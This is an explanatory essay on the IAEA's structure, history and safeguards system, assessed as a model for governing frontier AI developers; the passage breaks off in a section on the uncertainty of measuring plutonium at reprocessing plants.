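# The limits of the International Atomic Energy Agency as a model for governing AI

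## What the agency does and who decides in it

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) is an intergovernmental organisation in Vienna, founded in 1957. It promotes civilian nuclear technology, publishes safety standards, and checks that states do not divert nuclear material to weapons. It had 182 member states in September 2026, according to allAfrica's *Southern Africa* (2026), a report on that month's elections in the agency. Politicians, researchers and heads of AI companies have discussed it as a model for an international body that would oversee advanced AI. However, the IAEA inspects states under agreements they sign, while the most capable AI models come mostly from private companies (frontier developers). What can the designers of a body that would oversee AI companies learn from an agency that inspects states?

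Krawec (2026) observes in *Mapping IAEA Verification Tools to International AI Governance* that critics who dismiss the comparison outright tend to judge the organisation as a whole, citing general differences in technology, enforceability or the role of states. Such objections are too general to settle much, because the IAEA includes an aid programme, a corps of inspectors and a political board of 35 governments, each with its own powers and record.

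### Three tasks

The IAEA's first job was to promote atomic energy. Its founding treaty, the Statute, commits it to "accelerate and enlarge the contribution of atomic energy to peace, health and prosperity". It does this by training scientists, sharing technical information and helping members obtain material and equipment. Much of this work has little to do with power stations. Angola's programme with the agency, for example, covers health, agriculture and water as well as energy, according to allAfrica.

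The second task is safeguards, the accounting, inspection and monitoring by which the agency checks that nobody diverts nuclear material to weapons. Under the Statute, the agency applies safeguards to whatever it has supplied or supervised, and to anything else only when the states concerned ask. Davenport (2022), in *The Evolution of a Nonproliferation Icon*, a review of Elisabeth Roehrlich's history of the agency, notes that it did not hire its first inspector until two years after its founding and carried out its first inspection only in 1962. Developing countries suspected that the great powers were using inspection to ration nuclear technology. In Davenport's reading, the agency's promotion and control of the technology depended on each other, because states let inspectors in in return for access to it.

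The agency's third task is to advise on safety, where it has the least power to compel states. It writes standards for protecting health and property from radiation. These standards bind its own operations and the projects it assists, but a state that builds a reactor without the agency's help can choose whether to follow them.

### The organs

Every member has one vote in the General Conference, which meets once a year. The Conference approves the budget by a two-thirds majority, elects most of the Board and confirms the head of the agency. It can discuss a safeguards case and make recommendations, but it doesn't decide the case. Under the Statute, the Conference must approve the agency's reports to the United Nations, except reports of non-compliance.

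Those decisions belong to the Board of Governors, which has 35 seats. Each year the outgoing Board designates the ten members "most advanced in the technology of atomic energy", and then the most advanced member from each of the eight world regions that has none of the ten. The number of designated seats therefore depends on how the ten are spread across regions; *Governing dual-use technologies* (Wasil, Barnett and colleagues, 2024) puts it at 13. The Statute sets no criteria for "advanced", so the outgoing Board decides who qualifies. Its choices for 2025–26 included Australia, Brazil, Canada, China, France, Germany, Japan, Russia, South Africa, the United Kingdom and the United States (IAEA, *Election of Members of the Board of Governors*, 2025). The General Conference elects the other 22 members by region for two-year terms, and an elected member cannot run again in the same category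 for the next term. Elections are staggered, and the IAEA (2025) announced eleven new members in September 2025.

A country gets a designated seat on the Board for its technical standing alone. According to the EU's diplomatic service, the EEAS (2026), when the Board designated members for the coming year in June 2026, the EU called it "unacceptable" that Russia, a designated member, continued to violate the sovereignty and territorial integrity of another IAEA member. In the same statement, the EU acknowledged that the Board had based its designations on the Statute.

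Changing the formula is very hard. *A Long and Tiresome Journey* (Mayhew, 2026) traces the Board's growth from 23 seats to 35 and counts 12 members that cannot sit on it because they belong to no regional group. Negotiations that ended in 1999 produced an amendment that is still not in force. An amendment needs two-thirds of the votes in the General Conference and then formal acceptance by two-thirds of all members, or 122 of 182 governments, each following its own constitutional procedure. Wasil and colleagues expect an AI body to face the same problem of giving weight to the technically leading states while representing everyone else. If that body also copied the IAEA's amendment rule, it could be unable to change its initial balance for decades.

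The Director General runs the staff. The Board appoints him for four years, with the Conference's approval, and he works under the Board's authority. He and his staff, including inspectors, may not take instructions from any government, and they must not disclose the industrial secrets they learn on the job.

### The treaty and the four kinds of agreement

The inspectors' main work comes from a separate treaty, the Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), in force since 1970. States without nuclear weapons promise never to acquire them and accept IAEA safeguards on all their nuclear material. In return they get access to civilian nuclear technology and a promise from the nuclear-armed parties to negotiate towards disarmament. The treaty recognises five nuclear-weapon states, those that had exploded a device before 1967: the United States, Russia (then the Soviet Union), the United Kingdom, France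 and China. It lets them keep their weapons and does not oblige them to admit inspectors. All five sat on the Board in 2025–26, which gave them a say in what happens to the states that must accept inspections.

A state can join the IAEA without joining the NPT. India, Israel and Pakistan have been IAEA members since 1957, according to the IAEA's *List of Member States* (2024), but have never joined the NPT. Joining either one is not enough to give inspectors access. A state has to conclude a safeguards agreement, and its terms set what the inspectors may see. The agency's general rules are not binding by themselves. In the older safeguards document reproduced by the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies (2026), a provision becomes binding only once an agreement that incorporates it has entered into force.

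The oldest kind of agreement, called item-specific, covers only particular facilities, fuel or equipment in a country's programme, often because a foreign supplier made inspection a condition of sale. India, Israel and Pakistan have such agreements, as Energy Jobline's *IAEA Applied Safeguards for 190 States* (2025), a reprint of an IAEA news item, explains.

The NPT requires every party except the five nuclear-weapon states to have a comprehensive safeguards agreement, which covers all of the state's nuclear material. These agreements follow a model text, INFCIRC/153, which a committee of member states negotiated in 1970 and 1971. States with very little nuclear material can add a small quantities protocol, which suspends most of the detailed duties. The Board tightened the protocol's standard text more than twenty years ago, but some states still have the old version, and the agency can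 draw no conclusion for them, as the EU complained in the EEAS's *EU Statement on Agenda item 5(c)* (2026).

The five nuclear-weapon states have voluntary offer agreements with the agency. Each agreement lists certain civilian facilities that the agency may choose to inspect, and according to Nuclear Engineering International, the state can withdraw material from safeguards. These states are known to have weapons programmes, so the agreements can show a willingness to accept inspections but not the absence of such a programme.

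The Additional Protocol, drafted in 1997, supplements these agreements. It gives inspectors more information and access to more places, which matters most for detecting undeclared activity (nuclear work or material that a state was required to report but did not). The protocol is voluntary, and several states have refused to negotiate one.

The IAEA reported that it applied safeguards in 190 states in 2024. Of these, 182 had comprehensive agreements, and the other eight were the five nuclear-weapon states plus India, Israel and Pakistan. The IAEA (2025) counted 191 states with a safeguards agreement in force as of 30 June 2025 and 144 with an Additional Protocol, 138 of which also had a comprehensive agreement. The Nuclear Weapons Ban Monitor's *The obligation to have Safeguards Agreements and Additional Protocols with the IAEA* listed four states, excluding the nuclear-armed ones, that had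 no comprehensive agreement at the end of 2024. Two of them, Guinea and Somalia, brought agreements into force in 2026, leaving only Equatorial Guinea and South Sudan without one.

The agency's safeguards agreements cover much more than it can vouch for. Its strongest finding, the "broader conclusion", is that all of a state's nuclear material remained in peaceful use, which implies that nothing was hidden. It reached that conclusion for 75 states for 2024. For most of the other states with a comprehensive safeguards agreement, it could conclude only that the material they had declared remained in peaceful use.

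In all four kinds of agreement, a state answers to the agency. A company that runs an enrichment plant answers to its own government, which must impose the agency's requirements and enforce them. An AI agency designed this way would deal with the US or Chinese government, and its requirements would bind a frontier developer only as far as that government's domestic law made them binding.

### From a declaration to the Security Council

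Suppose that a state with a comprehensive agreement, and no right to nuclear weapons, has kept some plutonium off its books.

The process begins with the state's own declaration. Each facility measures its nuclear material and lists it by type, quantity, form and location, and the state sends the list to the agency in Vienna. A government can defeat the system by leaving plutonium off the list. Routine inspections start from the list, so inspectors may never visit a site that isn't on it.

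Inspectors then go and check. The Statute gives them "access at all times to all places and data", but only for what the agreement places under safeguards. The agency must consult the government about which inspectors it sends, and the government may have its own officials accompany them. The government can also keep them out. The agency has no police or power of search and cannot force its way in, and the Statute requires it to respect the sovereign rights of states. Refusing access does damage even when the government is hiding nothing, because the agency relies on continuity of knowledge, an unbroken record of where material is and how much there is. The IAEA (2026) told its Board in June 2026 that, after almost twelve months without access, it had lost this record for Iran's declared material at the sites that Israel and the United States attacked a year earlier.

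Analysts in Vienna compare what the state reported with what inspectors found and with other information, including trade records, published sources and tips from other governments. No government has a formal right to stop the analysts from concluding that there is a discrepancy, and this is the best protected step in the process. A more likely problem is that others won't accept the evidence. Davenport notes that the agency's use of intelligence from member states remains contested, and that Iran dismisses the material against it as an Israeli fabrication.

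The agency next asks the state to explain. It can request documents, samples or a special inspection, which is an additional visit outside the routine ones, used when the state's information is inadequate. The state's best tactic at this stage is delay. It can answer in part, answer a different question, or offer a visit next month. The Statute allows a "reasonable time" to correct a breach but doesn't say how long that is.

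If the answers don't satisfy the Director General, he reports to the Board. The text of the Statute requires him to pass on any non-compliance that inspectors report. Deciding when an unanswered question has become non-compliance still takes judgement, and a cautious Director General can keep describing a case as unresolved. The Board can press him, as it did over Iran when it asked for a full assessment by spring 2025 at the latest. The IAEA wrote *NPT Safeguards Agreement with the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2025) to meet that request.

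Then the Board votes on a non-compliance finding, the formal decision that a state has broken its agreement. Each governor has one vote, a simple majority of those present and voting decides, and nobody has a veto. If all 35 vote, 18 are enough to pass the finding. Blocking it takes a coalition, or enough governors who are unwilling to take a side. The Statute does not stop an accused state with a seat on the Board from voting. Under a comprehensive agreement, the Board can act without proof of a bomb, or even of diversion, if the agency is "not able to verify" that no diversion has taken place. The Board used that wording against Iran in June 2025. This rule matters because otherwise a state could protect itself by obstructing the inspectors until nothing could be proved.

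After the Board makes a finding of non-compliance, it must report the finding to the UN Security Council, a step known as referral. The Statute provides that the Board "shall report" but sets no deadline, so a majority can delay the report. In the Iranian case, the Board made its finding but put off deciding the timing and content of the report. The UK government's *NPT Safeguards Agreement with Iran* (2026) shows that a year later Britain, France, Germany and the United States were putting another resolution to the Board.

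In the meantime the Board can impose some penalties itself. It can cut off technical assistance and call for the return of material and equipment that came through the agency. It can also recommend that the General Conference suspend the state's rights as a member, which takes a two-thirds vote. These penalties hurt a government that depends on the agency's help, but one that makes its own fuel in its own plants has much less to lose. It can also leave the agency, as North Korea did in 1994.

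Only the Security Council can impose binding sanctions or authorize the use of force. Any of its five permanent members, which are also the five states that the NPT allows to have nuclear weapons, can veto a resolution. A member can use its veto to protect an ally or trading partner as well as itself. Davenport describes how, over several years, Russia opposed attempts in the Council to tighten the restrictions on North Korea for its missile tests. If a sanctions resolution does pass, each UN member must put it into effect itself, as Wasil and colleagues point out. A government that does this slowly, or only on paper, can weaken a penalty that the inspectors, the Board and the Council have all supported.

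## From the failed plan of 1946 to the agency of 1957

Eleven years before the IAEA was founded, the United States proposed a much stronger agency. It would have owned the world's uranium, run the most dangerous plants and punished offenders, with no government able to veto the punishment. The Soviet Union rejected the proposal. The agency that the two powers later accepted could inspect only what a state had agreed to show it.

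### Ownership instead of inspection

In January 1946 the US Secretary of State appointed a committee under Dean Acheson, a senior official, to work out how to control atomic energy internationally. Acheson brought in a board of consultants led by David Lilienthal, head of the Tennessee Valley Authority, a public development agency. The board included business executives, one of them from the chemical company Monsanto. The result was the State Department's *A Report on the International Control of Atomic Energy* (1946), better known as the Acheson-Lilienthal report.

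The consultants considered and rejected letting countries run their own nuclear plants under international inspection, which is roughly how the IAEA works today. *The Acheson-Lilienthal Report* argued that if every country could lawfully run plants that make bomb material, each would compete with the others, and inspectors alone could not police the competition. The consultants therefore wanted to deny countries the legal right to do dangerous nuclear work. An international Atomic Development Authority would own or lease every useful deposit of uranium and thorium, keep searching for new ones, and control the plants that produce fissile material, the uranium or plutonium that can sustain a nuclear explosion. Cheating would have been easier to recognise because any national enrichment plant would have been a violation, whereas inspectors today have to work out what the government is doing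 with the plant's product.

The plan let private companies and national bodies do the safer work under licence, rather than have the authority own everything. *The Acheson-Lilienthal Report* argued that a total monopoly would change so many business practices in the United States that the whole scheme might become unachievable.

The authority's other job was to promote the beneficial uses of atomic energy. *The Acheson-Lilienthal Report* took both aims, security and promotion, from the resolution that set up the UN Atomic Energy Commission in January 1946. The two jobs were compatible in this design because the same body would have developed the technology and controlled the dangerous plants. The IAEA later took on both jobs, but it was not given control of the plants.

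Bernard Baruch, the American delegate, presented a version of the plan to the UN commission in June 1946. He added what he called "condign punishments" for violators and insisted that no power could veto them. According to Fischer's *History of the International Atomic Energy Agency*, the United States would stop making bombs and destroy its stock only once the authority was working effectively. Fischer helped negotiate the IAEA's Statute, spent more than two decades on its staff, and wrote the book for its fortieth anniversary.

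Andrei Gromyko replied for the Soviet Union on 19 June by reversing the order. States would first sign a convention banning nuclear weapons, then destroy all existing ones within three months of the convention taking effect, and discuss controls only after that. Moscow also objected to losing its veto, especially in a body that the West would probably lead. A year later it offered something closer to a compromise. Countries would keep their own plants, report on them and accept inspection. Fischer compares this proposal to the system that states accepted under the NPT twenty years later, except that the proposal would also have covered the United States and the Soviet Union. Washington and its allies rejected it because they judged the inspections too weak. The UN commission ended its work in 1949, after 200 sessions.

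Those who think the United States missed a chance for agreement point to advice that its leaders ignored. The physicist Niels Bohr urged President Roosevelt in 1944 to tell Moscow about the bomb project. In September 1945 Henry Stimson, the Secretary of War, urged President Truman to approach Moscow directly, and warned against negotiating with "this weapon rather ostentatiously on our hip". Congress passed the McMahon Act in July 1946, while the UN was still debating Baruch's plan. The act barred Americans from sharing nuclear information, even for industrial use, until effective safeguards existed. R. L. Beckman, whom Fischer quotes, concluded that the act made an early surrender of the weapons to international control "virtually impossible" without further legislation.

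Stalin is the main reason to doubt that a chance was missed. He had launched an all-out bomb programme within weeks of Hiroshima, and Fischer doubts that he would have accepted even the friendlier approach that Bohr and Stimson wanted. The sceptics' argument is stronger by June 1946, because each side's offer required the other to take the risk first, a problem that a more tactful American delegate could not have removed. Baruch's plan would have let the United States keep its bombs while the Soviet Union handed over its mines and plants. Gromyko's would have had the United States disarm before anybody could check what the Soviet Union was building.

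### Eisenhower's fuel bank

By 1953 the Soviet Union and Britain had both tested bombs, ending the American monopoly. US companies feared losing the civilian nuclear market to British and Canadian competitors. It also seemed too late to verify that neither superpower had hidden a stock of weapons.

President Eisenhower tried a different approach in his "Atoms for Peace" speech to the UN General Assembly on 8 December 1953. The nuclear powers would each give part of their fissile material to a new agency, which would store it, guard it and distribute it for peaceful uses. The material would no longer be available for bombs, and in time neither superpower would have enough for a decisive surprise attack. Eisenhower said the plan could start without the "irritations and mutual suspicions" of negotiating worldwide inspection. Davenport points out that the speech did not mention safeguards.

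Vyacheslav Molotov, the Soviet foreign minister, protested to John Foster Dulles, the US Secretary of State, that the plan would spread weapon-grade material around the world. Gerard Smith, an American official, later recalled having to explain to Dulles that Molotov was the better informed of the two. When the Soviets asked how the United States would prevent this, the best answer the Americans had was that "ways could be found".

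The bank never worked. The United States pledged 5,000 kg of uranium-235, the Soviet Union 50 kg and Britain 20 kg. Fischer calls the idea a "technical fix" that could not replace a political decision to disarm, and the growth of the arsenals supports his view. Between 1952 and 1960, the American arsenal grew from 1,200 warheads to 18,700, and the Soviet arsenal from 50 to 1,700.

### What the negotiators conceded

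The United States began drafting the Statute in early 1955 with seven friendly governments, most of them uranium producers. Their draft required very little of members, who would have to pay dues but would accept inspection only if they took the agency's help. The Soviet Union agreed to join the talks that July, and in February 1956 it entered the negotiating group with Czechoslovakia, Brazil and India.

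The Americans then proposed detailed inspection rules, modelled on those in their own bilateral agreements. India led the opposition. Its delegation, which included the physicist Homi Bhabha, wanted to wait until the agency was operating and then settle the rules case by case. India objected to safeguards on natural uranium, because they would favour countries with their own deposits. It also objected to safeguards that followed nuclear material through each later generation of fuel, because a country that accepted help once would never be free of inspectors. And it opposed letting the agency demand custody of surplus plutonium, which Bhabha said would allow "23 gentlemen in Vienna" to dominate the countries they assisted. France, which resented American efforts to keep it from getting the bomb, supported India on natural uranium.

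India lost most of these arguments. French and Swiss delegates found a compromise that kept the power over surplus plutonium in the Statute. India did win a phrase limiting the agency's rights to those "relevant to the project or arrangement", so an inspector who came to check one reactor had no rights over the rest of the country's programme. Its delegation also devised the regional formula still used to allocate the designated seats on the Board. The Soviet Union won a clause that sends questions of international security to the Security Council, where it had the veto that Baruch had tried to remove.

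Thailand, evidently prompted by the United States, proposed a clause allowing the agency to apply safeguards to any of a state's nuclear activities if that state asked. Some delegates thought this naive because they could not imagine a government asking for inspectors. The clause was added and later became a legal basis for the NPT inspections.

American officials had their own doubts in 1956. The official history of the US Atomic Energy Commission, which Fischer quotes, describes promotion and control as contradictory aims because "the success of the one tended to hurt the cause of the other". Nobody yet knew whether effective safeguards were technically possible. John Hall, who ran the commission's international work, asked whether the United States should abandon Atoms for Peace, but concluded that it should not because other suppliers would step in and might care less about weapons. The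 combined mandate therefore assumed that supplying the technology with conditions was safer than leaving others to supply it without them. Political scientists have since tried to test that assumption with statistics.

### An agency without its intended work

Eighty-one governments approved the Statute in October 1956, and it entered into force in July 1957. By then the agency's purpose had largely disappeared. Fischer, in *Looking back*, an essay for the agency's thirtieth anniversary, lists four tasks that Eisenhower had in mind, none of them in early prospect:

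1. The agency would reverse the arms race by drawing down American and Soviet stocks of fissile material. It was already clear that this would not work.
2. It would distribute the material to countries short of electricity. But competitive nuclear power was much further off than Eisenhower had imagined, and there was a glut of nuclear material.
3. It would apply safeguards to make sure that recipients used the material peacefully. It had no safeguards system yet, and nothing to safeguard.
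4. It would be the world's clearing house for nuclear information. A UN conference in Geneva had already disclosed most of the secrets in 1955.

The agency found other work in technical assistance and in promoting radioisotopes for uses such as medicine and farming, but it made little progress on safeguards. In June 1958 the Board rejected, by 17 votes to 6, an Indian proposal to postpone setting up a safeguards division, and it held 25 meetings on whether to recruit the division's first staff. Japan and Canada tried to break the deadlock by asking the agency to safeguard three tons of Canadian uranium for a Japanese research reactor. The Board agreed in 1959, but it did not approve general rules until 1961, and those covered only small reactors. Governments could reject individual inspectors, had to receive at least a week's notice of normal inspections, and could choose the inspectors'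 route into the country. In its first inspection, in 1962, the agency checked the design of a small research reactor in Norway.

Suppliers had meanwhile found that they could do without the agency. The United States had signed bilateral agreements with 42 countries by the end of 1959. These deals let Washington choose who received its material, while an international agency would have had to consider any member, including Soviet allies. They also came with American inspectors at a time when the agency had no working inspection system. Buyers generally found it simpler to deal directly with the manufacturer, at no greater cost. Both superpowers were also using reactors to win friends. The Soviet Union required only a promise of peaceful use and the return of the spent fuel, without bilateral or IAEA safeguards.

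The United States, the agency's main sponsor, caused the worst setback for the agency's inspectors. In 1958 it agreed to supply Euratom, the nuclear community of six Western European states, and to let Euratom do the inspecting. Sterling Cole, the agency's American Director General, protested to Eisenhower. The US governor on the Board warned that without a compromise "we might just as well consider the IAEA finished". Eisenhower and the State Department cared more about tying West Germany into Western Europe. The agreement kept IAEA inspectors out of most of Western Europe until 1978. It also gave Moscow less reason to support them, since Moscow most wanted West Germany's nuclear industry watched.

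### Why Moscow changed its mind

Soviet officials had described safeguards as a capitalist spider's web meant to throttle the nuclear progress of developing countries. But in June 1963 their representative, Vassily Emelyanov, told a startled Board that his government had always regarded safeguards as the agency's most important task.

Fischer gives three reasons why the Soviet Union began to support safeguards in 1963. Its relations with Washington had improved after the Cuban missile crisis. It had also helped China towards a bomb and then fallen out with it, and so had learned the danger of giving nuclear assistance without conditions. But he has "no doubt" that the underlying cause was fear of West Germany's growing nuclear programme. That fear probably explains why Moscow wanted strong safeguards better than it explains why Moscow changed its position in 1963. Moscow already distrusted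 West Germany in 1958, yet it sided with the critics of inspection then, and in 1963 it still had no assurance that IAEA inspectors would ever work there. The improved relations with Washington and the break with China fit the timing better.

The Board extended safeguards to reactors of any size, then to reprocessing plants in 1966 and fuel fabrication plants in 1968. The United States began to require IAEA safeguards in new and amended bilateral agreements, except with Euratom. All its customers except Japan objected at first, preferring the American inspectors they knew, but they gave in because they depended on American supplies. By mid-1970 the Board had approved agreements with 32 states, covering 68 research reactors and 10 power reactors.

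### Weak first, stronger later?

People often conclude from this history that governments had to accept a weak agency to have one at all, and could strengthen it later. The first claim is plausible, since the strong plan failed and 81 governments approved the weak one. But the Soviet proposal of 1947 offered another option, which would have put inspectors in both superpowers. The West rejected it, though Moscow might not have honoured it anyway. Still, the superpowers' exemption from inspection was partly their own choice and not simply a concession to reluctant developing countries.

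Elisabeth Roehrlich, the historian whose book Davenport reviewed, gives the best argument for starting with light controls. She holds that the IAEA began as a "development agency" and that its offer of technology attracted the broad membership that safeguards later needed (discussed in Rentetzi, Buns and colleagues, 2024, *Roundtable Review 15-24*). Rentetzi wonders whether this argument still holds after Russia's seizure of Ukrainian nuclear plants, because the agency's mandate assumes a clear line between civilian and military uses. Roehrlich also warns that international organisations tend to tell their own history as a "narrative of progress", and her warning applies to Fischer's book.

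The agency did grow stronger, but it had unusual help. Both superpowers came to want the same thing, and the United States could make inspection a condition of supply. Thailand's clause also meant that inspections could be extended to a state's whole programme without amending the Statute. None of this reduced the superpowers' own arsenals, and Fischer calls the agency "essentially irrelevant" to them for nearly forty years. An AI agency that followed the same path might gain power over countries that buy advanced chips or models well before it gained any over the United States or China, where the leading developers are. It might also be too slow. The IAEA took eleven years from its founding to establish rules for reactors, reprocessing and fuel fabrication, and in that time France and China tested their first bombs.

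## The inspection rules of 1971 and the interests of private industry

The NPT required countries such as West Germany, Italy and Japan to accept safeguards on all their nuclear material, including in commercial plants whose American and British competitors were exempt. A committee of governments wrote the inspection rules in 1970 and 1971, and the industrial countries used the committee to protect their firms.

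### Spies and exempt competitors

The objections began while the treaty was still a draft. In 1967 British diplomats reported deep concern in Bonn, Brussels, The Hague, Luxembourg, Paris and Rome, according to a summary by the Wilson Center Digital Archive. Officials there feared that the IAEA would absorb the powers of Euratom, which already inspected its members' plants, and that inspectors from the nuclear-weapon states would collect commercial secrets. A US intelligence report in the same archive describes West German critics' fears that inspectors from communist countries would spy on Western industry, and that Moscow could hamper West German research by making claims about the country's civilian programme.

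Washington tried to meet some of these objections in the treaty itself. *The President's Trip to Germany (Chancellor Adenauer's Funeral), April 1967, Background Paper* (1967), a briefing paper for President Johnson in the Wilson Center Digital Archive, covers West German suggestions that American officials put into the draft. The finished treaty's preamble favours following the flow of material with "instruments and other techniques at certain strategic points". If instruments at a few points could track material through a plant, inspectors would need to see much less of the plant. Fischer links many of the preamble's ideas on safeguards to Wolf Häfele and Karl Wirtz, who led the nuclear research centre at Karlsruhe in West Germany.

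Johnson answered the complaint about exempt competitors in December 1967 by offering to let the IAEA inspect American civilian plants too, except those with direct significance for national security. Britain made a similar offer. These offers led to the voluntary offer agreements, which reduced the unfairness without removing it. The IAEA Bulletin (1990) still described safeguards on all civilian material in the nuclear-weapon states as a future possibility.

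West Germany signed the treaty but kept its strongest bargaining tool, ratification. In its signing statement, reproduced in IALANA's *Vorbehalte der Bundesregierung bei Unterzeichnung des NPT 1975* (2020), it insisted that inspection leave the rights of Euratom and its members unaffected and said it intended to postpone ratification. The Soviet Union feared West Germany's nuclear programme, so a treaty without West Germany would have been worth much less to it.

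### The bargain in the committee

The Board set up the committee on 6 April 1970, a month after the treaty entered into force, and opened it to every member of the agency. The committee had little time because the treaty's first parties had to start negotiating their agreements within 180 days. Vestergaard (2016), in *The History of the Starting Point*, counts 82 sessions between June 1970 and March 1971, with about 50 states represented. Bruno Straub, a Hungarian scientist, chaired much of the work. This made some NATO governments uneasy, but Fischer thinks he did it very well.

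The United States, the Soviet Union, Canada and most of Eastern Europe wanted inspectors to have wide access, though neither superpower would be subject to the rules it was proposing. The Euratom countries and Japan, which would be, wanted the text to set out in detail how inspectors were to work.

The Euratom delegations won two important concessions. Safeguards would apply only to nuclear material, whereas the older rules had also covered plant and equipment. And on routine visits, inspectors would go only to strategic points agreed in advance. Japan proposed that the agency check only whether a government was carrying out its own controls, without verifying the government's findings. The agency would then have been auditing procedures without knowing whether the plutonium was there. The United States and the Soviet Union insisted that inspectors take independent measurements, and Japan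 and the Euratom countries gave way.

Uranium exporters also benefited, because inspectors would not check uranium concentrate, although governments would report its export. The Board quickly approved the 116-paragraph result, INFCIRC/153, as the basis for negotiations. Only France dissented, over how to share the costs, and it later withdrew its reservation.

### What inspectors may see

The published text, the IAEA's *The Structure and Content of Agreements Between the Agency and States* (1972), defines a strategic point as a location that the agency selects when it examines a plant's design. Inspectors take measurements there, or use seals and cameras, and the points together must provide all the information that safeguards require. In principle, inspectors can therefore give up access to some rooms and still learn what they need, but in practice this depends on the agency having picked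 the right points from a design that the government supplied. Inspectors may visit the plant to check that design.

The older rules, reprinted in the *NPT Briefing Book 2026* (2026), let the agency inspect "at all times" any reprocessing plant that handled more than five kilograms of plutonium a year, or the equivalent in uranium. The 1971 rules set a ceiling on routine inspection of 50 inspector-days a year for each reactor, pooled across the country. For a plant that handles plutonium, the ceiling is at least 450. Inspectors must normally give 24 hours' notice at such plants and a week's notice at most others. They can make some visits unannounced, but where practicable they must tell the government the general periods in which to expect them.

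Several provisions protect commercial secrets directly:

- The agency may ask only for the minimum information it needs. If a government considers a design especially sensitive, inspectors study it on the government's premises and don't take it to Vienna.
- A government can ask the agency to draw an accounting boundary around a commercially sensitive step in the process. Inspectors then measure what goes into that step and what comes out.
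- A government can reject any proposed inspector, and the agency must suggest somebody else. West Germany could therefore turn down a Soviet inspector, though if a country's repeated refusals obstruct inspections, the Director General can take the matter to the Board.
- Agency staff may see confidential information only if their duties require it. The agency can publish even a summary of the material it safeguards only if the Board decides to and the countries concerned agree.

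These provisions are sensible answers to the fear of espionage. The accounting boundary is probably the cleverest, because it lets inspectors verify a process without learning how it works. But the last provision makes it hard for outsiders to judge how well the inspections are going. Outsiders would also struggle to judge the inspections of an AI agency that promised developers the same secrecy.

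The most serious limit was on inspecting places that a government had not declared. The rules give the IAEA the right and the duty to ensure that safeguards cover all of a country's nuclear material. But to inspect undeclared sites, it must request a special inspection and obtain the government's agreement, or persuade the Board that action is "essential and urgent". The negotiators had concentrated on the known plants of large industries, and the danger of this became obvious only when Iraq's hidden programme was discovered in 1991.

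A government can also remove material from safeguards for a military use that the NPT permits, such as fuel for a submarine reactor. It must tell the agency how much material is involved and agree on when safeguards will resume. The agency has no right to approve the military activity or to learn its classified details.

### The government between inspector and operator

Since the agency deals with governments, not companies, the 1971 rules require each government to set up a national system of accounting and control. The government compiles its reports from the operator's records and must report any changes in stock to the agency within 30 days after the end of the month in which they happened. Inspectors compare these reports with the operator's records, take their own measurements, and then send their conclusions to the government.

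Inspectors may not operate the plant's equipment or give orders to its staff. They can only ask the operator to do something, and if it refuses, the agency can take the matter up only with the government. Krawec sketches a counterpart for AI, a confidential list of the hardware in a data centre, which could go straight from the company to an international body.

The agency inspects a country less often if it has a good national system of accounting for nuclear material. In deciding how often to visit, the agency considers the quality of the government's accounts, how promptly the government reports, and whether the operators are independent of the officials who check them. This saves work and rewards competent governments. It also means the agency relies most on national officials in the countries with the largest industries, where a discrepancy could involve the most material.

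Euratom wanted a bigger role than a national system would have. Its member governments told their negotiators to propose that Euratom apply the safeguards while the IAEA made only spot checks on Euratom's work. Fischer writes that the IAEA team didn't know about this mandate when the talks began, and that the proposal had no basis in the treaty. After long negotiations both organisations got the right to inspect, with Euratom's inspectors spending more days at each plant than the IAEA's.

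West Germany and six other Euratom members signed the agreement alongside Euratom itself on 5 April 1973, according to the Bundestag bill to approve it. Five of the seven had refused to ratify the NPT until they knew what inspections they would have to accept. The five ratified it together in May 1975. Some then had to pass laws before IAEA inspectors could enter their plants, so the agreement took effect only in February 1977. Arguments over the detailed arrangements for individual plants lasted until March 1979, nine years after the NPT entered into force.

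Japan, afraid of being treated worse than its European competitors, asked for the same terms. It got them on condition that it build a national system as effective and independent as Euratom's. The IAEA's negotiators maintained that both special arrangements rested on technical grounds. Fischer calls this "a convenient fiction", because the real purpose was to get West Germany and Japan to ratify. The concessions look reasonable given what the treaty would have been without those two countries, but they led to years of delay and to two sets of inspectors at the same European plants.

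Japan's negotiations also produced a standing advisory group on safeguards, whose members the Director General appoints after consulting their governments. The group still matters to how the system works because it set the standards for how reliably inspectors should detect missing material.

### How material accounting works

The 1971 rules make accounting the main safeguard. The agency divides a country's plants into "material balance areas", each with boundaries where operators can measure everything that enters and leaves. The operator's books show how much material should be inside. From time to time the operator takes a physical inventory, measuring what is actually there. The difference is called material unaccounted for:

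Material unaccounted for = (opening stock + receipts − shipments) − closing stock

Suppose an area starts the year with 100 kg of plutonium, receives 500 kg and ships 480 kg, so the books show 120 kg. If the operator finds only 117 kg, then 3 kg is unaccounted for. Somebody may have taken it, but it may also be stuck in the pipes or lost in the waste, or the scales may have been slightly wrong. The unaccounted-for amount can also be negative. The IAEA therefore has to state the limits of accuracy along with the amount.

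How much missing material should worry an inspector? The aim set in 1971 is "timely detection" of the loss of a significant quantity, the amount from which the agency assumes a bomb could be made. The committee left both terms without numbers. Lyman (2005), in *Can Nuclear Fuel Production in Iran and Elsewhere Be Safeguarded Against Diversion?*, sets out the goals that the agency later adopted:

| Material | Significant quantity | Time allowed for detection |
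|---|---|---|
| Separated plutonium | 8 kg | One month |
| Highly enriched uranium, not irradiated | 25 kg of uranium-235 | One month |
| Plutonium in spent fuel | 8 kg, or roughly two fuel assemblies from a common type of reactor | Three months |
| Low-enriched or natural uranium | 75 kg of uranium-235 | One year |

The less work a government would need to turn nuclear material into a bomb, the sooner the agency aims to detect that it is missing. The time limit for detection can be longer in countries where the agency has concluded that nothing is hidden.

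Seals and cameras supplement the accounts. A seal on a container shows whether anybody has opened it since the last visit, so inspectors needn't measure the contents again. Cameras record movements between visits. Both work well for fuel assemblies, which inspectors can count. They help less in a reprocessing plant, where the operator chops up and dissolves spent fuel to extract plutonium, and the material moves as liquid and powder.

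### Thirty bombs' worth of uncertainty

In 1990 Marvin Miller, of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, argued that the agency could not meet its own goal at a large reprocessing plant. A plant that reprocesses 800 tonnes of spent fuel a year, the capacity of the Rokkasho plant in Japan, handles 7,200 kg of plutonium a year if the fuel is 0.9% plutonium. A standard measurement error of 1%, the international norm at the time, comes to 72 kg, or nine significant quantities, even if no plutonium has been stolen.

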